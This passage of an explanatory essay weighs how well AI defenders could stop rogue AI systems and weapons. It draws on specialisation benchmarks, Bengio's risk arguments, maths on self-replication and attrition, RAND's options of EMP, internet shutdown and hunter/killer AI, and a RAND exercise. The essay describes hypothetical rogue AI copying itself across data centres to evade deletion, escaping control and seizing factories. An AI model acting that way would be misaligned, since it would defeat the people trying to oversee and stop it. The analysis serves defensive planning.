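LeCun has since co-written a longer defence of specialisation, though it is not about weapons. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with limited resources does better at a task if it doesn't spend them on unrelated tasks. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They don't expect a system that must also do unrelated tasks, such as folding laundry, to match it.

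They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no method of learning or search is best for every possible problem. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most possible problems have no pattern and nobody needs to solve them. One general method could still be the best at every problem people care about.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general, because it could learn anything a computer can if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these. Their reply is a good one for air defence, since a defender with 36 seconds to stop a drone can't use what it might have learned with more time.

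However, they concede that training on one task can improve performance on related ones, and that a general system may match a specialist by developing specialised internal parts. A rogue machine could have such parts too.

### What happened in chess

The history of computer chess seems to favour general methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used chips designed for chess and rules that experts helped write. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules of each game. In a match of 1,000 chess games it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest specialised programs, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn.

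AlphaZero's learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate player for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish was a chess specialist. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network, and Stockfish still only plays chess. The match showed that learning beat hand-written rules. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but they argue that a protein-folding system will still benefit from working only on proteins, even as it needs less and less human knowledge about them.

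Language models are general in the stronger sense that one model does many different tasks, and specialised chess programs have beaten them easily. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models and found that OpenAI's o3, on a low-effort setting, reached a rating of 758 against chess engines, which is about beginner level. o3 is now an old model, and even a model that plays badly can run a chess program such as Stockfish, which is free. LeCun's $30 toy would beat most people, but not a person using Stockfish.

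Chess also has fixed rules, whereas a rogue machine losing to a specialised interceptor could attack the interceptor's power supply or its owners instead.

### Specialists and generalists in 2025 and 2026

Computer programming offers an unusually clear comparison between a specialised AI model and a newer general one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company trained o1, a general model, further for a programming contest and gave the resulting version, o1-ioi, a hand-designed method for choosing among thousands of candidate solutions. These changes raised its rating on Codeforces, a contest website, from 1,673 to 2,214. The newer general model, o3, reached 2,724 without a hand-designed method. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored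 396, enough for a gold medal.

This doesn't refute LeCun, because o3 was trained with much more computing power than o1. When OpenAI started from the same model, specialising helped a great deal, adding 541 points. But the next general model scored higher than the specialist, so a specialised defender may soon lose its advantage if a rogue machine runs on a newer model.

Results in computer vision are more mixed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general systems with specialist models and people on 55 sets of tests. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares Astra with 40 systems designed to control robots on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. The table gives scores from both papers, and higher is better in every row.

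| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in images | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects in images | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Outlining objects in video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Robot tasks that test generalisation | 33.4 | 15.8 |
| Robot tasks that need precision | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Long robot tasks | 21.5 | 33.7 |

Astra had the best average on the robot tasks, 29.0 against 24.9 for the best specialist, although that specialist won three of the five categories. GPT-5.5, an earlier general model, had averaged 1.1. A month later, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reported that Astra, running in a better control program, beat every system on the public leaderboard at 22 tasks. It picked up objects in general 98% of the time, but picked a particular object off a moving conveyor belt only 34% of the time, compared with 4% for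 the best earlier system.

General models have also beaten specialized ones in fields far from robotics, such as predicting chemical properties (Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues, 2026, *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*).

These results show that specialised machines do not always win. But they are still better at several things an interceptor must do, such as tracking an object across video frames and moving precisely. A general system is better suited to recognising an unfamiliar situation and planning a response.

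Specialised and general models also work well together. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compared robot controllers that shared one design. On 50 household tasks, specialised controllers scored 0.58 out of 1 and a single controller for all the tasks scored 0.45, although part of the gain came from choosing the best trained versions and settings. On the full set of 100 tasks, the specialised controllers completed 40.6% of attempts. Adding a general model that diagnosed failures, and a way of turning its advice into movements, raised this to 45.4%. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested another combination, in which a specialist supplied 85.6% of the robot's movements and Astra supplied or corrected the rest.

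A rogue machine could combine a general planner with specialised tools in the same way, so both it and the defender could benefit from specialisation.

A defender that relied on specialisation alone would also be vulnerable to situations outside its training. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about an ideal general language model, one that keeps every distinction any of its tasks requires. Such a model matches each specialist at the specialist's own task and does better wherever the situation calls for a distinction the specialist never learned. For example, a defender trained only to tell Shaheds from airliners might not distinguish a quadcopter from a bird. Real systems have limited capacity and fall short of this ideal, so specialists can still do better at their own tasks. But an intelligent opponent would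 look for situations the specialist wasn't trained for. The simulated interceptor that learned to catch only evasive drones had this weakness, and it missed most of the drones that hovered.

### "Good AI" against "bad AI"

A popular version of LeCun's argument relies on numbers instead of specialisation. If everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. Bengio makes two main objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

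An AI with a well-meaning owner can still behave dangerously. Suppose 990 of 1,000 owners mean well, but 2% of their AIs behave dangerously. There are then about 30 dangerous AIs instead of ten, and about 20 of them belong to well-meaning owners.

The other objection is that 970 good AIs might still lose to 30 bad ones, because the attackers can strike first and choose the attack that defenders are least able to stop. Bengio's example is a biological weapon, which an attacker could prepare in secret and release all at once while the defenders were still looking for a cure. A machine designed to shoot down drones would be useless against it. Armies have rarely used biological weapons, mainly because they might infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

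Bengio had already agreed with the optimists in 2023 that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help to counter a rogue AI of about the same intelligence. He also thought that secret projects would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists than legitimate ones. He worried most that someone might discover an algorithm that made one AI far more capable than all the others. If the defenders had ten times as many computers, but the rogue machine's software got 30 times as much work out of each one, the rogue machine would have three times as much effective computing power until the defenders made the same discovery.

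He also pointed out that people probably need to know how to make powerful AI safe before they can build a trustworthy defender. If they knew how, fewer machines would have aims of their own, and the defenders would mostly face machines that someone had captured or misused.

Bengio suggested estimating the risk of catastrophe over ten years by multiplying several probabilities:

risk = *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

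Here *A* is the chance that a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI. *B* is the chance that someone then deliberately gives one a catastrophic goal, and *C* is the chance that someone's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe. If *A*, *B* and *C* are each 50% and *D* is 90%, the risk is 3.75%. Raising *D* to 99% cuts the risk to about 0.4%. A defender that always won would make *D* 100% and the risk zero, however many people built dangerous machines. The optimists therefore have good reason to care about defence, but they need evidence that *D* is very close to 100%.

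Governments and large companies own far more computers, factories and weapons than most rogue machines are likely to control. They can also build different kinds of defender. If ten defenders each have an independent 20% chance of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Governments and companies can also prepare in advance by putting aircraft in hangars, stockpiling interceptors and testing their defences against simulated attackers.

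Preparation takes time, however, so it has to start before the threat is obvious. Bengio proposed that an international organisation design a safe superhuman AI in advance to help protect people from rogue AIs. He called this a "tricky form of protection" and did not want to rely on it alone.

### Defenders have to obey the law

A rogue machine can steal money, break into computers and cross borders without permission, but the owners of an AI defender usually can't let their machine do any of these things. In the United States, even a company that shoots down a drone over its own factory may be committing a federal crime, because the law treats the drone as an aircraft. Private companies can't legally jam the drone's radio link either.

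How much this matters depends on why the machine is rogue. If it has malfunctioned, its owner will normally be glad for someone to stop it. If its owner is misusing it, the owner may object, and the police may need evidence of a crime before they act. A machine with its own aims could prepare for months without visibly breaking any law.

Borders make it harder to use AI defenders against a rogue machine. The drone that escaped NATO jets in November 2026 crossed into three countries after leaving Belarus, and those countries could share fighters only because they were allies. Sending a defender into an unfriendly country could look like an act of war.

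Asking for permission also takes time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 30 kilometres during a ten-minute phone call.

Governments can reduce the delay by deciding in advance who may stop which machines, and where. In wartime they have usually done this already. Ukrainian gunners, for example, don't need a court order to shoot at Shahed drones. Defenders who obey the law can also get help that a rogue machine can't. Banks can freeze the machine's money, companies can cut off its computers, and people who see it can report it to someone they trust.

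Legal limits slow defenders down but don't make them helpless. Removing all the limits would be a mistake, because they also protect people from the defenders.

### Armed defenders as a danger

As Bengio understood him, Russell worried that protector robots could be misaligned too. A more ordinary worry is that defenders make mistakes, as they did in the friendly-fire shootings of 2003 and 2026.

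A large force of defenders could mistakenly attack something harmless on any day, while rogue weapons may be rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 armed defenders and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of making this mistake. That would produce about 37 mistaken attacks in ten years. If each attack killed one person, stopping a single rogue weapon in that time would not make up for the deaths if the weapon would have killed 30 people, but would far outweigh them if it would have killed 3,000.

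An attacker could also take control of the defenders. They would be especially useful because they are already armed, close to valuable targets and able to identify themselves as friendly. If they all accept software updates from one source, a single fake update might turn thousands of them against their owners at once.

Defenders may also share a flaw with the machine they are meant to stop. Suppose one AI model in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes it attack people in some unusual situation. A defender that runs on an unrelated model would have a 1% chance of such a flaw. But if the defender runs on the same model as the rogue machine, it very probably has the flaw too, because the rogue machine's behaviour is strong evidence that their shared model is flawed.

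Using the same model has one benefit, since defenders can search an exact copy of their opponent for weaknesses. It would be safer to test against that copy but build the defender from a different model. Even then, the protection is only partial, because companies train different models on much of the same text, and the models may learn some of the same mistakes.

### Police for machines

LeCun answered that the defenders would police only AI systems. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he added that AI systems would be much easier to control than people, because their owners can change their objectives directly. As an example of such a change, he said that Facebook had stopped designing its service to maximise clicks several years earlier.

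Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both are partly right. Facebook did correct the mistake, but had years to notice it. The owners of an armed defender might learn of a mistake only after the defender had killed someone.

A limit on jurisdiction also depends on identifying targets correctly. A rule against attacking crewed aircraft would not have stopped the Patriot system from shooting down two of them in 2003, because its software had classified both as missiles and would not have applied the rule.

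Even a defender that identified every machine correctly could harm people. The rogue machine might be a car with a passenger inside, or software running on the same computers as a hospital's records.

Russell favoured machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. A defender built this way would hold fire when it was unsure. This would prevent many mistakes, but a rogue machine could exploit it by staying close to people.

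LeCun's proposal works better if the limits are physical. An interceptor drone that carries a net and no explosive can't do much harm to a crowd, whatever its software does, although a drone it catches may still fall on someone. Such an interceptor could stop a quadcopter, but not a jet-powered Shahed or a missile. A weapon powerful enough to stop those could also destroy an airliner.

The defender's software involves a similar choice, between narrow and broad AI. Bengio considers specialised AI systems much safer by nature, because they lack a broad understanding of the world and people are unlikely to lose control of them. That supports building narrow defenders, as LeCun suggested. But a narrow defender is also more likely to fail against an attack its designers did not expect, and one with a broad enough understanding to cope would be harder to control.

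## Machines that are replaced and controllers that are copied

A defender can destroy every weapon that attacks and still face the same threat a month later. The rogue side may build more weapons, and the program that controls them may run on a computer far from the fighting. To end the threat, the defender has to destroy weapons faster than anyone replaces them, and may also have to stop every copy of the program.

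### When a force shrinks

A force of machines shrinks only if its losses exceed its replacements. If it starts with *N* machines, gains a share *g* of its current number each week and loses a share *l*, its size after *t* weeks is:

machines = *N* × (1 + *g* − *l*)^*t*

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 machines adds 10% a week and loses 8%. After a year it has about 2,800 machines. If it adds 8% and loses 10% instead, about 350 are left.

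The defenders destroy about 7,200 machines in the year the force grows, but only about 3,250 in the year it shrinks. Destroying many machines is therefore poor evidence of success unless the defenders also know how many new ones have appeared.

The formula is too favourable to the defenders, because it assumes that they destroy the same share of the force however large it becomes. Suppose instead they can destroy at most 110 machines a week. A force of 1,000 that grows by 10% a week gains 100 in the first week and loses 110, so it shrinks, slowly at first, and disappears after about six months. If the defenders start two weeks late, they face 1,210 machines, which gain 121 in the first week and lose 110, so the force keeps growing and reaches almost 17,000 a year later.

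### Factories and supplies

Optimists can reply that replacement is the weak point, because weapons need factories, chips, fuel and transport, which are mostly large, slow to rebuild and easier to hit than a drone in flight. If the force of 1,000 machines loses 8% of its remaining machines each week and gets no replacements, only about 13 are left after a year, even if the defenders shoot no better than before.

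Defenders can also limit the size of the force by destroying only some of its machines or by slowing production. A factory usually adds a fixed number of machines a week, however large the force is. If it makes 100 a week and the defenders destroy 8% of the force each week, the force levels off at 1,250 machines, because 8% of 1,250 is 100. Halving the factory's output halves that level, and so does doubling the share that the defenders destroy.

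This reply holds when the defenders know which factories matter, can reach them and can do without them, and when the rogue side has few finished weapons in storage. A group with 5,000 drones in warehouses could launch 100 a week for almost a year after losing its last factory. Iran, for example, was attacking again within months of the American strikes on its arms factories in 2026.

The supply of ordinary commercial parts is harder to cut off than production at a weapons factory. Nobody would bomb the factories that make the chips in Russia's AI-guided drones, because those factories also supply companies and hospitals in friendly countries. Governments have to rely on export controls, which Russia has got around.

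A drone that has malfunctioned has no supply line, so destroying it ends the threat. Someone who has captured or bought weapons may be able to buy more. A machine with aims of its own would find it harder than a government to replace lost weapons, because today's factories and mines need thousands of workers, any of whom could report it or refuse to help. That is a good reason to think people could cut off its supply of weapons, at least until robots can do most of this work.

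### Machines that copy themselves

The argument about factories would fail against a machine that could build copies of itself from whatever it found. Nobody has built such a weapon, but engineers have debated the idea for decades, and it shows what happens when machines become very easy to replace.

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, described microscopic machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including more of themselves. He warned that dangerous ones would be much simpler to design than a defence against them, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. He thought people could build the defence only after the dangerous machines had become possible, leaving a dangerous period in between.

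Drexler's answer was an "active shield", a force of tiny machines that would hunt dangerous ones much as white blood cells hunt germs. Engineers would develop it by building attackers and defenders and letting them fight inside sealed laboratories. He was optimistic because living things have resisted invading organisms for more than a billion years, though he admitted they have often failed. Defenders also fight on home ground, where they can prepare positions, stockpile resources and call on allies.

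Drexler's optimism depends on who is ahead. He expected the country or group that first mastered the technology to gain an overwhelming lead and prevent rivals from catching up. Its shield would then face only what an attacker could gather in secret. He thought the outcome of an open-ended arms race between equals would be hard to predict.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is about tiny self-copying machines that could eat the environment, which is what "ecophagy" means. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to live off plants and animals would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds or so to copy itself. If nothing slowed the copying, one such machine could in theory convert all life on Earth into copies of itself in about two hours.

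Building each kilogram of new machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, so faster copying would make the machines easier to detect. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to finish.

Freitas also worked out a case with much less warning than twenty months. Solar-powered machines floating in the air could copy themselves about every 46 minutes, using carbon from the atmosphere, until they blocked out the sun. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the machines once they reached about 1% of the number needed, about three and a half hours before they blocked out the sun.

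Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final number. That is a million times as sensitive, but at the same growth rate the warning would be only four times as long, about 14 hours. Because growth is exponential, defenders need their equipment in place before they detect anything. He proposed keeping 88 kilograms of defensive machines at each of a million sites, ready to sweep the atmosphere with extremely fine nets in about 24 hours. The sky would already have gone dark by then, but the machines would multiply much more slowly without sunlight, so the defenders could catch up.

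For a direct fight, he gave a version of the growth condition. Defenders can hold a self-copying force constant if:

defenders ÷ attackers ≥ time to find and destroy one attacker ÷ time for an attacker to copy itself

The formula compares the total mass of each side, which is the same as comparing numbers if the machines are equally heavy. If an attacker needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself and a defender needs 100 seconds to find and destroy it, one defender for every ten attackers is enough. If finding and destroying it takes 10,000 seconds, there must be ten defenders for every attacker. Freitas expected destruction to be much faster than copying. But the defender's time includes the search, which takes longer as the surviving attackers become rarer.

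Freitas argued that defenders have three advantages. They can prepare in advance, they can concentrate on fighting while the attackers also have to multiply, and they need fewer resources to destroy a complex machine than the attackers need to build one. However, he thought only preparation would remain fully effective once the attackers stopped multiplying and began to destroy, presumably because they too would then be destroying, which is easier than building.

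Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a self-copying machine would probably break down or switch to other work after a finite number of copies. If each machine makes an average of 1.5 copies before it fails, and defenders destroy 40% of the copies before they can multiply, each machine leaves 0.9 successors on average and the population dies out. Freitas and Merkle conclude that countermeasures should be feasible but would take a lot of effort to develop and deploy.

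Drexler later played down the danger of runaway machines. In a paper summarised in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny machines fixed inside a factory could do the same work more simply. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. They wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine, but they worried more about ordinary weapons made in the new factories, which would be easier to build and attract more investment. The argument about supply lines would apply to these weapons too, although a desktop factory would be much harder to find than a steelworks.

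### Programs that run in many places

Software resembles Drexler's self-copying machines more closely than any existing weapon does. He observed in 1986 that inspectors could limit a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons are fairly large, but that AI software is intangible.

A running program still depends on chips and electricity, and people can cut off either. But copying a program is much faster than building a drone. If the program and its data take up one terabyte, a connection that carries ten gigabits a second can transfer a copy in about 13 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so destroying the computer it runs on may destroy only one of many copies.

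Suppose that a rogue program has 1,000 copies and defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding and erasing each one. On average, about ten copies survive, and the chance that none survive is about one in 23,000. If ten survivors double every day, there are more than 1,000 copies again within a week.

That rate of growth depends on finding more computers. A large AI model may need racks of specialised chips, so it can't run on a phone. A copy stored on a disk can't control a weapon until a computer runs it. The optimists' argument about factories also applies to data centres, and it is strongest early on, when the program runs in one building and the building's owners can cut the power. Once it runs in hundreds of buildings that also handle payments, hospital records and air traffic, cutting the power could do more harm than the program has done.

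Stopping the controller doesn't necessarily stop its weapons either. A drone that carries its own software and already has a target can complete its attack after every data centre has gone offline.

### RAND's three global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how the United States might respond if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was likely to, and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, chose three options that might have worldwide reach and that one country might carry out quickly on its own.

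The United States could explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Near its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks no one can predict the actual damage without setting off such a pulse.

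Covering a large area would also take many warheads, because each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be staggered, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

The side effects could be worse than the threat. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might wreck power lines while computers inside buildings survived. A blackout that cut off the AI's electricity would also cut off the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better if defenders knew which ones to target.

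**A global internet shutdown.** This would try to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdraw the routes between networks.** If the largest network companies all stopped announcing routes to their parts of the internet, most of it would become unreachable. But many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the government would need control of nearly all of them at once.
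- **Shut down the address system.** Thirteen root servers support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.
- **Disconnect cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

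Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies that had already spread could keep running, and people would have to find and erase them without the internet. The shutdown could also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run power stations.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI tools for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue program and delete it. Both would have to break into computers, including ones the rogue AI was defending, and the vermin would have to keep changing to avoid being wiped out.

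The vermin could also slow down every other program on the computers they entered. A built-in off switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The hunter has a similar problem, because the freedom it needs to beat the rogue AI might also let it escape human control. Its main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. This argument resembles LeCun's case for a dedicated defender, but it relies on greater resources as well as specialisation.

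Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than an internet shutdown or nuclear explosions, but highly speculative. He suggests combining the three, perhaps using the tools to hunt down and erase the rogue AI, a shutdown to limit its return, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown could also keep the tools from reaching their targets.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore especially important. His conclusion is strong evidence that people could not simply switch off an AI that had spread worldwide, but it applies much less to one that is still in a few known places. He deliberately left out local measures such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, which he thinks could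 make a rapid response possible if countries agreed on them in advance.

### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

RAND also asked people to make such decisions under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

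In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, which might let them replace the machines they lose.

The participants' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition, preferably with China in it. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not easily do all of these at once, because mobilising against China would make cooperating with it very difficult. If they wrongly blamed China in the first week, they could lose the help they needed in the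 second.

They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted secure communications, backups for essential services, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

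Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the AI might control, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. Companies own most of these machines, and many come from abroad. Some participants suggested building in physical off switches, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might ignore an electronic command. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights, because a hacker or a repressive official might also be able to use the switches.

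Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. That is weak evidence about real AI, because the scenario's designers chose how far the AI spread. The exercise is better evidence about the government's preparations, because Smith and colleagues report that people with relevant experience repeatedly asked for plans and equipment they believed the United States didn't have.

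The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on whether civilians should help by destroying machines. Some participants thought the threat might justify a form of civil defence in which people smashed robots and vehicles that the AI could use. Others objected that people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. A delivery van that an AI could turn into a weapon might also be a neighbourhood's only way to get food, and wrecking the van would not erase any copy of the program.
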